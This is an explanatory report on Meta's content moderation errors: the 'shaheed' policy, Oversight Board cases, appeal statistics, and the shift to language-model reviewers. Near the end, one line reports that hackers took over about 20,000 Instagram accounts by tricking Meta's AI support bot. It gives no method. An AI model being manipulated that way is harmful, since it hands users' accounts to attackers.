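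The Combat Antisemitism Movement called the word "an honorific term for murderers", according to JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*. That is true of some uses but wrong as a general description. The Algemeiner's *Language Matters* (2024), an opinion piece, acknowledged that the word also describes innocent victims, but objected that once Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, users would be able to call him a shaheed as long as the post contained no signal of violence. This was a fair reading of the proposal, and Israel did kill Sinwar that October. The two sides disagree about whether such a post is harmful when it doesn't celebrate any violence.

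CyberWell, an organization that monitors antisemitism online, checked 300 Facebook posts that its software had marked as probably antisemitic and reported the results in its comment to the Board, *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01* (Cohen Montemayor, 2023). Some of the posts combined "shaheed" with praise of listed people and were still online despite the ban. Because CyberWell chose the posts for likely antisemitism, the sample can't be used to estimate how common such praise was, but it does show that the ban was missing some of the speech it was meant to catch. Posts that combine the word with explicit glorification of violence would also break the Board's narrower rule, so the remedy for them is better enforcement.

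### What Meta changed

Before adopting the rule proposed in the Board's policy advisory opinion (PAO), Meta tested whether the Board's three signals were enough. Its staff applied draft guidance to real posts from the countries where the word appears most. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the three signals, together with Meta's other rules, caught "the most potentially harmful content" without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta published no figures from this test. On July 2, 2024, it agreed to adopt the new rule in full.

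By October, Meta had rewritten its instructions to reviewers. They now allow posts to call dead people on the list "shaheed" in social and political discussion, including news reporting. Meta removes a post if it falls outside those contexts and also contains one of the three signals.

The only published measure of the effect comes from the Oversight Board. Its data team counted Facebook and Instagram posts that contained the word "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. If the sample of 31,498 posts included every such post from both periods, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86.

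The increase is consistent with fewer removals, but it doesn't measure them. The count includes posts about accident victims and other people not on the list, which Meta had always allowed. It excludes most posts by ordinary users, because they rarely reach 50,000 views. The second period also included the killing of Sinwar, which would have led people to use the word more under any rule. A comparison with similar words that Meta had not restricted would have helped separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the news. The figure also doesn't show whether the additional posts included more praise of terrorism, as opponents of the change had feared.

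Meta could have published the number of posts it removed for the word before and after the change. It agreed to keep testing its classifiers' accuracy under this policy but refused to publish the results by language or region. The Board had also asked how Meta sets the scores at which software removes a post or sends it to a reviewer. Meta considers this request complete, but the thresholds it mentions in its progress report are for penalizing accounts.

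### The wider rule and the other lists

Meta promised in 2025 to put the new rule on "shaheed" into its public standards. As of October 2026, its public *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* standard doesn't mention the word or the three signals. The standard allows Meta to remove "unclear or contextless references" to people in the most serious tier, including positive ones that don't glorify violence. Someone who posts a dead man's portrait without a caption can therefore still lose the post, whether or not it contains "shaheed".

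Meta had earlier replaced its ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification" to allow more political speech. Experts told The Intercept (2023) that the new term would probably be just as ambiguous. The 2026 war with Iran raised the same problem on a larger scale. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organization, so posts that support its missile launches may break the rule, while users can freely praise the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle reports that Israel asked Meta to remove posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, whom the United States and Israel had killed on the first day of the war. Meta complied with some of Israel's requests about the war, but its grounds for doing so are unclear.

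Meta also keeps lists of words that it treats as slurs, which have to be checked country by country because a word's meaning and force vary. In response to another of the Board's recommendations, it audited the lists for 22 countries that held elections in 2024. Meta has refused SMEX's request to publish its list of dangerous organizations and its list of completely banned terms. It told the Board that publishing the list of organizations could weaken enforcement and endanger its employees. Without the list of banned terms, users whose posts disappear can't tell whether a banned word was the reason, and outsiders can't look for mistakes like the one that blocked #AlAqsa.

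## A news report, an artwork and a cartoon restored by the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can follow a single removal from the first flag to the last appeal, which outsiders rarely can, because it questions Meta about the cases it takes. Three of its decisions concern critical speech that Meta admitted it should have left up: *Wampum belt*, about an Indigenous artist's work, *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), and *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In each case the user appealed to Meta and lost, and Meta found its mistake only after the Board had picked the case.

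| | Artwork | Taliban report | Police cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | Early August 2021 | January 20, 2022 | September 2020 |
| Removed | The day after posting | The same day | January 2022 |
| Views | Over 4,000 | About 300 | 3 |
| What singled it out | Two classifiers | An unfinished user report, then a classifier | A match with a banned image |
| What removed it | A reviewer | A reviewer | Software |
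| Restored | August 27, 2021 | February 25, 2022 | About a month after removal |

### A report on Afghan girls' schools

The newspaper in the Taliban case is based in Hyderabad, has the largest circulation of any Urdu paper in India and claims more than a million daily readers. Its Facebook post reported an announcement by Zabiullah Mujahid, the Taliban's spokesman, that schools and colleges for girls and women would open on March 21, the start of the Afghan New Year. They did not open as announced. The post linked to a longer article on the paper's website.

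A Facebook user clicked "report post" but never finished the form. That was enough to trigger a classifier, which flagged the post as a possible violation of Meta's rule on dangerous organizations. An Urdu-speaking reviewer decided that the post praised the Taliban and removed it. The page's administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer reached the same conclusion.

Meta's rules allowed people to report on banned groups, so both reviewers were wrong. The Board thought their mistake was understandable, because Meta's internal guidance counted a post as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, and news that the Taliban planned to reopen girls' schools might well have that effect. Meta told the Board that its exception for reporting covers news items that contain praise, but it had never given reviewers a definition of reporting. It also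 preferred that reviewers not infer users' intentions, and by default it removed posts when those intentions were unclear. This put plain news items like this one at risk of removal.

According to internal documents that journalists obtained, Meta let users post the Taliban's public statements without adding any reporting or condemnation from late August to September 3, 2021. The newspaper's post would apparently have been allowed under that exception, but it was published four months after the exception ended.

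When Meta removed the post, it gave the administrator and the page one standard strike and one severe strike each. It blocked the administrator from posting publicly for three days, and from broadcasting live or buying advertisements for longer. Meta cancelled the strikes and the longer block when it restored the post, but the three-day block had already ended.

### Why the post never reached a third reviewer

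After the failed appeal, the post entered a queue that Meta calls High-Impact False Positive Override, or HIPO. This system looks for posts that Meta may have removed by mistake, whether or not anybody has complained. Outsourced reviewers check the queue, and Meta restores a post if they find no violation. It also restores posts that match something a reviewer has already cleared.

Software gives each removed post a priority score for review, based on how likely the removal was to be a mistake, how many people would probably see the post, how sensitive the topic is and who posted it. Meta has not published the formula. As a simplified example, suppose the score is the probability of a mistake multiplied by expected views. A news report with a 90% chance of having been wrongly removed and 300 expected views would score 270. A joke with a 5% chance and 20,000 expected views would score 1,000,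 so reviewers would check the joke first. This order reduces the number of views lost to wrong removals, but it puts reports for small audiences at the back of the queue.

Some posts with low scores will never be reviewed if reviewers can't keep up. If the software adds 1,000 posts a day to the queue and reviewers can check 300, the backlog grows by 700 a day, and new posts with higher scores keep going in ahead of lower-scoring ones.

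Meta told the Board that nobody reviewed the newspaper's post because its score was too low and too few Urdu reviewers were available. Urdu has about 230 million speakers, but the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers in mid-2022, and they also did other work. The Board's summary gives this as the number while the post was waiting, but its full decision dates the figure to mid-2022, some months after Meta had restored the post. The Board thought that a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have scored high enough for review in any case.

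Two Urdu speakers had read the post, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the original removal. A third reviewer working from the same guidance might have made the same mistake.

The newspaper's page used to be part of cross-check, a program that gives some accounts an extra review before Meta removes anything, but a change to the program left it out. Meta still kept a list of accounts, including some news outlets, whose posts its own employees had to check before removal. The Board thought Meta would probably not have removed the report if the newspaper had been on that list.

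### A slogan in the title of an artwork

A wampum belt is an Indigenous North American art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. In May 2021, unmarked graves came to light in Kamloops, British Columbia, at a site where a residential school had once housed Indigenous children. The artist made this belt after that discovery and titled it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native children in the United States, and summarized the policy of forcing them to give up their culture.

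The artist put the title in quotation marks, described each scene on the belt and apologized to survivors for any pain the work might cause. The post said its "sole purpose" was to raise awareness of what had happened. It mentioned the slogan to condemn it, which Meta's hate speech rule expressly allowed.

One classifier scored the post as possible hate speech, but with low confidence. A second predicted that many people would see it, so Meta's system sent it to a reviewer even though no user had reported it. A human reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region wrongly removed it as hate speech, and another in the same region wrongly rejected the appeal.

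Meta told the Board that reviewers did not need to know the slogan's history, because the artist had stated the post's purpose. But the reviewers' guidance said that a clear statement of intent would not always be enough to keep up a post containing hate speech, and that they should remove such posts if the intent was unclear. Meta couldn't explain why the same error occurred twice, because reviewers don't record reasons for their decisions.

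Choosing posts for review by their predicted audience can stop hate speech before it spreads, but as the Board pointed out, it also makes Meta more likely to remove powerful art that opposes hate. If two posts have the same low score for hate speech, only the one expected to be widely shared goes to a reviewer, who might misread it.

An appeal to a second reviewer works well if the first one made a random slip, but much less well if reviewers generally misread that kind of post. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 acceptable posts, 50 of which quote hate speech to condemn it. They wrongly remove 2% of the ordinary posts and 60% of those that quote hate speech. Everyone whose post is removed appeals, and the second reviewers make mistakes at the same rates.

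| Acceptable posts | Number | Wrongly removed | Still removed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
| Quote hate speech to condemn it | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49 | About 18 |

In this invented example, the first reviewers are right about 95% of the time, and appeals correct more than 60% of their errors. Almost all the remaining errors affect people who were condemning hate speech.

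The Board criticized Meta for measuring its accuracy on hate speech as a whole but not on the posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. As with the word "shaheed", good overall figures could hide errors on these posts. When the Board asked how well the classifier performed and whether its thresholds were appropriate, Meta said it had not had enough time to prepare the information.

Meta restored the post on August 27 but did not tell the artist until September 30, two days after the Board asked to see the message. The message did not mention that the Board's involvement had led to the correction.

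### One cartoon and every copy of it

The Colombian cartoon imitates the crest of the National Police. Three officers with raised batons kick and beat a person who lies bleeding next to a book and a pencil, and the motto reads "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". A user posted it as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing, and Meta's software deleted the comment sixteen months later.

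The deletion came from Meta's matching software, which found the cartoon in one of the company's banks of banned images. It did not involve a toxicity score or any other prediction about what the cartoon meant. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, explained the usual method in its comment to the Board. A program converts the banned image into a string of characters called a hash, does the same to other images and compares the results. With a perceptual hash, an image still matches after small changes such as a rotation or an added watermark. Larger changes, such as text across the picture, usually prevent a match.

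The software ignores why somebody posted an image. This works well for images of child sexual abuse, which are generally illegal to share in any context, but much less well for a photograph of a massacre, which the killers might post to celebrate and a reporter might post as news.

Meta can set a bank to delete matching images, cover them with a warning or leave them alone. It can check images as users upload them or search through those already online, which explains how the software found a comment from 2020. The cartoon was in a bank meant for images connected with criminal organizations. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, but it told the Board that a reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. The Board's decision leaves open whether two people misjudged the cartoon or the two-reviewer rule was not applied.

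The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason, saying the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. It later told the Board that both decisions had been wrong.

By then 215 users had appealed the removal of the same cartoon, and 210 of them had won. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost. Reviewers wrongly upheld the removal in about 2% of these appeals, so nearly all the copies would probably have stayed up if people had judged each one separately instead of relying on automated matching.

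Winning an appeal restored only that user's copy. The image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep deleting other copies. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the user's copy was removed. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not taken the cartoon out of the bank. It isn't clear whether the engineers had alerted the staff who could rule the image acceptable.

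Meta eventually restored the other copies and cancelled the related penalties. It told the Board the total number of removals but refused to let the Board publish it, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

Judging how well an image bank works requires checking the posts it removes as well as the images in it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank contains 1,000 images, of which 990 belong there. If each of those 990 matches 20 posts, the software correctly removes 19,800 posts. If the other ten are popular political cartoons that each match 2,000 posts, it wrongly removes 20,000. About half of the removals are then errors, even though reviewers chose the right image 99% of the time. A cartoon about police violence is the sort of image that people copy widely during protests.

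Matching systems can also wrongly flag content when no reviewer has made a bad decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites Meta's report that it restored more than 413,000 items in early 2022 after a software bug caused its matching system to flag them.

### What Meta changed

The Board's recommendations addressed three faults: reviewers who misread a text, too few reviewers for a language, and software that repeated one mistake many times. Fixing one does little about the others. For example, hiring more Urdu reviewers would not have removed the cartoon from the bank.

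To reduce misreading, the Board asked Meta to narrow its definition of praise and tell reviewers that a news report may include positive statements about a banned group. Meta lists both changes as complete in its *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table last updated in August 2026. After the artwork case, the Board also asked Meta to measure how accurately reviewers apply the exceptions to the hate speech rule, and whether accuracy varies with their location. It wanted Meta to test whether reviewers do better when they know that a user has disputed the first decision.

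Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* described in January 2022 some experiments Meta had already done on appeals. In 2018, Meta let users write an explanation when they appealed a second time, and told reviewers that the posts had been reviewed before. Only 2% of the information users supplied supported reversing the decision. Most users simply disagreed, and some only expressed anger. A 2020 test that gave users a menu of reasons was more promising. According to the Oversight Board, users can now add context when they appeal a hate speech removal. This may help someone whose post was ambiguous, but the artist had already explained the purpose in the post.

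Measuring accuracy on the exceptions was harder. Reviewers mark a post only as violating or not, so Meta had no ready sample of posts that were acceptable because they condemned hate speech. Asking reviewers for a reason would reduce the number of posts they could check. In its reply on the Taliban report, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta said it was exploring labels that would let reviewers record which exception applied. The 2026 table lists the assessment of the reporting exception as complete but gives no results.

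The Board asked Meta to add reviewers to the queue for likely mistakes and to make the ranking more sensitive to news. Meta tested changes in nine languages, including Urdu, and planned to share reviewers among its various systems for preventing mistakes. Its table lists both recommendations as complete but doesn't show how many Urdu reviewers the queue now has, so it is unclear whether enough of the shared staff speak Urdu for the change to help.

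Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several measures for the image banks. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which applies after a small number of successful appeals over an image, if enough of the appeals succeed. The software then stops acting on the image until somebody has reviewed it again. If Meta had set the breaker to trip after ten successful appeals, it could have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal. But the breaker still depends on users appealing, so if the police frighten people out of drawing attention to a cartoon, the software may go on deleting it.

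Meta said that staff for some banks identify images with many appeals within 48 hours. It lists the recommendation to recheck such images as complete, and the one to set time limits for all banks as still in progress. Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that a bank is one part of a larger system and that a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is reasonable for a bank that sends matching posts to reviewers, but the bank in the Colombian case deleted them, and the later step restored only the copies whose owners appealed.

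"Complete" in Meta's table means that Meta has done what it agreed to do, which may be only part of what the Board requested. The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, and it could confirm from published information that Meta had fully implemented 60 of them and partly implemented 47.

### Eight failed reviews in Somaliland

The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) shows that tired reviewers and faulty tools can also cause an appeal to fail. The case involved a Facebook page with about 90,000 followers that described its work as freelance journalism. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 without gaining international recognition, and its authorities put heavy pressure on the press. In January 2025, the page published four posts in Somali. Two were about the president's foreign trips and mentioned that the authorities had banned media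 coverage. The others were about an official ceremony and a political conference.

Two users reported the page. A single reviewer took down the whole page for hateful conduct and removed the four posts, which nobody had reported. The posts attacked no one, and Meta could not explain the decision. The removals did not come from a toxicity score. The Board noted that malicious reports from people linked to the state are a risk in Somaliland, but did not say that any had occurred in this case.

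After the journalist appealed, six people, including the original reviewer, reviewed the four posts a total of eight times without correcting the error. Meta blamed "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and a fault in the software, which processed a case automatically if a reviewer stepped away and left it open. Some of the eight reviews may therefore not have involved a decision by a person. A separate appeal about the page itself got too low a priority for human review, and software closed it. The Board found ten other removals in Somaliland that Meta then admitted were wrong.

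Like the Indian newspaper, the page was missing from Meta's list for extra review. Meta also has a registration program for journalists, but it excludes freelancers and does not operate in Somalia. Meta's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025), which it updated with its response in January 2026, promises to add more journalists, human rights defenders and activists to the list. So far Meta has added them after somebody warned that it had over-enforced its rules against them or might soon do so, and it is looking for ways to identify them earlier. Meta already stops reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions in some cases, and is considering extending this to others.

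### What a successful appeal proves

The 210 successful appeals over the cartoon are strong evidence that Meta was wrong to ban it, because every appeal concerned the same image. Most appeals concern different posts, so their success rate is much weaker evidence that any particular ban was wrong.

As the first section noted, users across the EU win 30% of their appeals to platforms. Even if the second reviewers are always right, so that 30% of the appealed removals were wrong, the error rate for all removals depends on whether people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people without one.

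| Likelihood that a wrongly removed post leads to an appeal, compared with a correctly removed one | Share of all removals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| Five times as likely | 8% |
| Twenty times as likely | 2% |

The same 30% could therefore come from a platform that gets almost half of its removals wrong or from one that gets one in fifty wrong. The second reviewers also make mistakes, as they did with the artist, the newspaper and the Somaliland journalist, so even the error rate among appealed posts may not be 30%.

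People's willingness and ability to appeal vary too. In 2024 a third of the cases users submitted to the Board came from the United States and Canada, and only 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa. Since early 2025, Meta has also let users avoid a strike for a first violation of many rules by completing a short educational exercise. A user whose post did not break the rules may find the exercise easier than an appeal, and the mistake then never appears in the appeal figures. The exercise is not available for severe violations such as glorifying dangerous organizations, so it would not help a newspaper in the same position as the Hyderabad one.

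The Board's own cases are even less representative. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It picks cases that raise important questions, such as the treatment of art about police violence. The Board shortlisted 130 cases when selecting its first 20, and Meta admitted that its original decision was wrong in 51 of them, or 39%, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body*. The Board called this a high error rate. It shows that Meta's internal appeals had missed dozens of errors, but it can't be applied to Meta's removals in general.

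The error rate for all removals has to be measured by judging a sample of them again, as Meta does for its precision figures, rather than from appeals. The Oversight Board drew this distinction in *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026). Meta had taken down a Chinese-language newspaper's page and six news posts, most of them about drug prices, under its rule on restricted goods because they showed pictures of medicines. The Board had earlier asked for regular checks of reviewers' accuracy under that rule, and Meta had pointed to its published counts of removed and restored content. The Board replied that those counts do not measure how often reviewers are wrong.

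## Meta's change of course on automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta said that its automated systems made too many mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), a video address, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced two changes to the filters. Software would search on its own only for illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and Meta would wait for users to report anything else. Meta would also require a higher score before the software removed a post. At the same time, it loosened some of its rules, including those on hateful speech.

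The change helped some critics more than others. Someone who quotes a racist insult to condemn it is less likely to have the post removed if software isn't searching for the insult. But Meta's software continued to search for terrorist content, so the rule on dangerous organizations, which accounted for most of the journalists' cases that 7amleh collected, was still enforced automatically. Relying on user reports also gives users more influence, and users of the neighbourhood network disproportionately flagged posts describing racism.

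FIRE, a US free speech group, welcomed the changes, partly because they would reduce false positives in automatic flagging. Inserra (2025), a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called them praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. EFF was encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated errors, but noted reports from the same week that some of these "mistakes" had heavily censored LGBTQ content. EFF hoped Meta would loosen restrictions for everyone, not only for disputed topics in US politics.

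### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta has published several figures on its errors since then, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Period | Meta's figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been wrong | All its platforms |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 50% fewer mistakes than in the previous quarter | United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Over 75% fewer mistakes | United States |
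| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% wrong on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | Worldwide |

Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% figure, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The 75% figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*.

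Social Media Today, a trade publication, objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes 500 posts with the same accuracy, 75 removals are wrong. Mistakes have fallen by 50%, but 15% of removals are still wrong. Something like this may have happened in early 2025, when Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in a quarter to 366 million. The comparison is loose because the claim about mistakes is limited to the United States and the spam figures aren't.

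If mistakes fell by 75% while removals only halved, 7.5% of the 500 removals (37 or 38) would be wrong, and the filter would be more accurate. Someone whose post stays up benefits whether the filter became more accurate or Meta just used it less.

The worldwide figures are more useful because they give the share of removals that were wrong, which doesn't automatically fall when Meta removes less. They suggest that Instagram has improved since late 2025 and that Facebook has hardly changed. Meta has two people label some of the sampled posts, and a third settles disagreements. It acknowledges that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement.

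A quarterly average can also hide a few bad days. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the bug lasted two days, it would have added only about 2% to the quarter's mistakes, but anyone reporting on a protest on those days would have run twice the usual risk.

### Abuse left up

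Zuckerberg acknowledged that the new approach would catch less harmful content. Mantzarlis (2025) predicted in *Let’s fact-check Mark Zuckerberg’s fact-checking announcement* that more users would suffer harassment once Meta stopped scanning for it. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the dull-sounding decision to wait for user reports might matter more than any of the other changes.

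Meta estimates how much abuse it misses by measuring prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Violent content and harassment rose on Facebook in early 2025, according to Engadget. Meta's proactive action against bullying fell by 20% over three quarters that year, Social Media Today found. Bullying on Facebook rose again in the third quarter, but Meta attributed this largely to new training for the reviewers who label the sampled content. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% of views at the end of 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed this rise to real-world events and reported little change in most other categories.

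These increases are small, and Meta's explanations may be right. But prevalence, like precision, depends on Meta's current rules, so an insult that Meta banned in 2024 and allowed in 2025 no longer counts. The figures therefore can't show whether the critics were right about harassment.

### Language models take over reviews

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use advanced AI for much more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce the new systems "over the next few years", deploying each one only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. The new systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80.

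The change came much faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. The Financial Times reported these figures, and Wallace (2026) later summarized them for Fortune in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) took the goal to mean nearly all decisions about posts and advertisements, but the other accounts limit it to certain kinds of content.

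Meta is therefore replacing the people who were supposed to catch the filter's mistakes. The language models taking over are probably better than the old classifiers. They handle satire and changing slang better, and the 2026 models tested on HateCheck recognized most rebuttals that quote hate.

The replacement could still make appeals less useful. The artist's appeal failed because the second reviewer made the same mistake as the first, and a model that judges the same text twice with the same instructions may repeat nearly all of its mistakes. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but does not promise this for every appeal about a single post.

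The examples of early success Meta gave in March involved scams, sexual solicitation, impersonation and stolen accounts. It said the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the examples involved hate speech, incitement or dangerous organizations, the rules under which Meta has most often removed critical speech by mistake. A fake shop is also easier to judge than hate speech, because people rarely post one to condemn it.

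Meta wants its AI support assistant to help users find out why the company removed their posts and how to appeal. But hackers have already broken into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot, Hutchinson reports.

### The claim of 13% fewer errors

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. For example, if reviewers correctly removed 900 posts and wrongly removed 100, the models would correctly remove 990 and still wrongly remove 87.

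An overall improvement can also hide a worse result for critics. The figures below are invented.

| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 80 | 57 |
| Posts that quote or report abuse | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

Here the model makes 13% fewer errors overall but 50% more on posts that quote or report abuse. It is just as possible that a model would make fewer errors on such posts, since good language models can often detect when a writer is quoting. To find out, an outsider would need separate error rates for each rule and language, and for posts that quote, report on or condemn abuse.

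An outsider would also need to know which reviewers Meta compared the models with, because it is much easier to outperform an exhausted contractor judging a dialect he doesn't speak than a specialist. Meta says that before it uses a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks". It has not said what those benchmarks are.

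The test's results also depend on who decided the right answers. Meta trained the models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If people with the same habits also labelled the test posts, shared mistakes would count as correct decisions, as probably happened with Meta's Arabic classifiers. Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence, meaning how much abuse remains. If similar models also moderate posts, the estimate could miss the same abuse that moderation misses.

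It is unclear which model the 13% figure applies to. Meta had been using Google's Gemini, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November it repeated the 13% and 10% figures and called them the results of its "latest tests". Either a new test gave the same two numbers or Meta was still quoting the earlier results.

Meta could settle most of these questions by letting independent researchers label a random sample of posts its models removed and posts they left up. Privacy makes this difficult, but Meta has already let BSR examine individual removals from 2021.

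### Employees' warnings

In June, Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models were still removing harmless posts or hiding them from other users, and that the company was moving too fast with too little oversight. They also thought Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

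In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English. One said mistakes were bound to happen when a company tried to "gut all human reviewers" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Another tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Even people who knew somebody at Meta had trouble reaching anyone who could help with a complicated case.

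The background to these complaints is a round of job cuts in the spring of 2026, when Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that the cuts included staff who worked on safety and abuse. APC, a network of digital rights groups, fears that the losses will hurt most in countries where online abuse has already led to violence. Employees described the remaining moderation groups as "skeleton teams". Accounts of the Guardian's article differ on whether some of these teams had lost or kept two thirds of their staff.

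Employees can see things that outsiders can't, but those who spoke were few and anonymous, and they have reason to be angry about the software that had just replaced their colleagues. They gave no error rates. Their most useful evidence is about appeals, because they tried to get mistakes corrected and know how hard it was. Some also suggested that an opaque AI system makes it easier to obscure a contentious decision. Meta replied that claims of enforcement based on politics or activism were "baseless" and that users can appeal.

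### The No Kings account

No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, held its fourth national day of action on Saturday, October 17, 2026, to encourage people to vote early in the midterm elections. Organizers said Instagram suspended the coalition's main account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reported the disappearance the same day.

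The public could see the account again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m., four hours after the suspension. Meta agrees that the suspension was a mistake and has apologized.

The cause is less certain because Meta's explanation changed overnight. On Saturday its communications chief, Andy Stone, blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. On Sunday he said a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at about four times the normal rate. Instagram's security system mistook this activity for a bot's, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Meta says an automated review found the mistake about an hour later.

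If Stone's second explanation is right, the security system reacted to how fast somebody was reading, not to what the coalition had written. In that case no toxicity filter was involved, and a model that understood the coalition's posts perfectly would not have prevented the suspension. The first explanation also describes activity rather than content. Only Meta has the records to confirm either explanation, though the coalition would know whether it had been using such a tool.

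A security rule of this kind can still harm activists the most. Most accounts never come near four times the normal rate. A protest group is most likely to exceed it on the day of its protest, when it is following hundreds of local events at once and a suspension would do the most damage. Meta could check large, established accounts before suspending them, as it does for some accounts before removing posts, but this would give a bot operator who had stolen such an account more time to misuse it.

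The coalition also said it had received reports that posts with the hashtag #NoKings and posts about early voting were inaccessible or seemed restricted across Meta's platforms. This remains an allegation. Stone's explanation covers one account and would not explain these reports. But such reports are weak evidence by themselves, especially on a day when thousands of people are posting about the same event.

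### President Lula's campaign in Brazil

On October 10, 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, through biased algorithms and restrictions imposed by AI. As president, Lula was not a powerless critic, but the case was rare because the court demanded an explanation from Meta while the dispute was still going on.

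One of the campaign's examples involved Meta's automatic translation. A user had commented "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", meaning that Flávio would end up in prison, but the English translation called him a future president. The Portuguese words "presidiário" and "presidente" look alike. Nobody removed the comment, but the translation made an insult read as support. The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts.

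The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Wallace gives the sequence that followed:

- On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day.
- On October 19, it found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate.
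- Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. It denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors.
- Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.
- Electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its rulings, including the requirement to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate.

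Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

Translation software clearly produced the mistranslation, but it is much less certain which system restricted Lula's posts or whether that system assessed their content. The "technical errors" Meta cited could have been a faulty classifier, a spam or security rule like the one in the No Kings case, or an ordinary bug.

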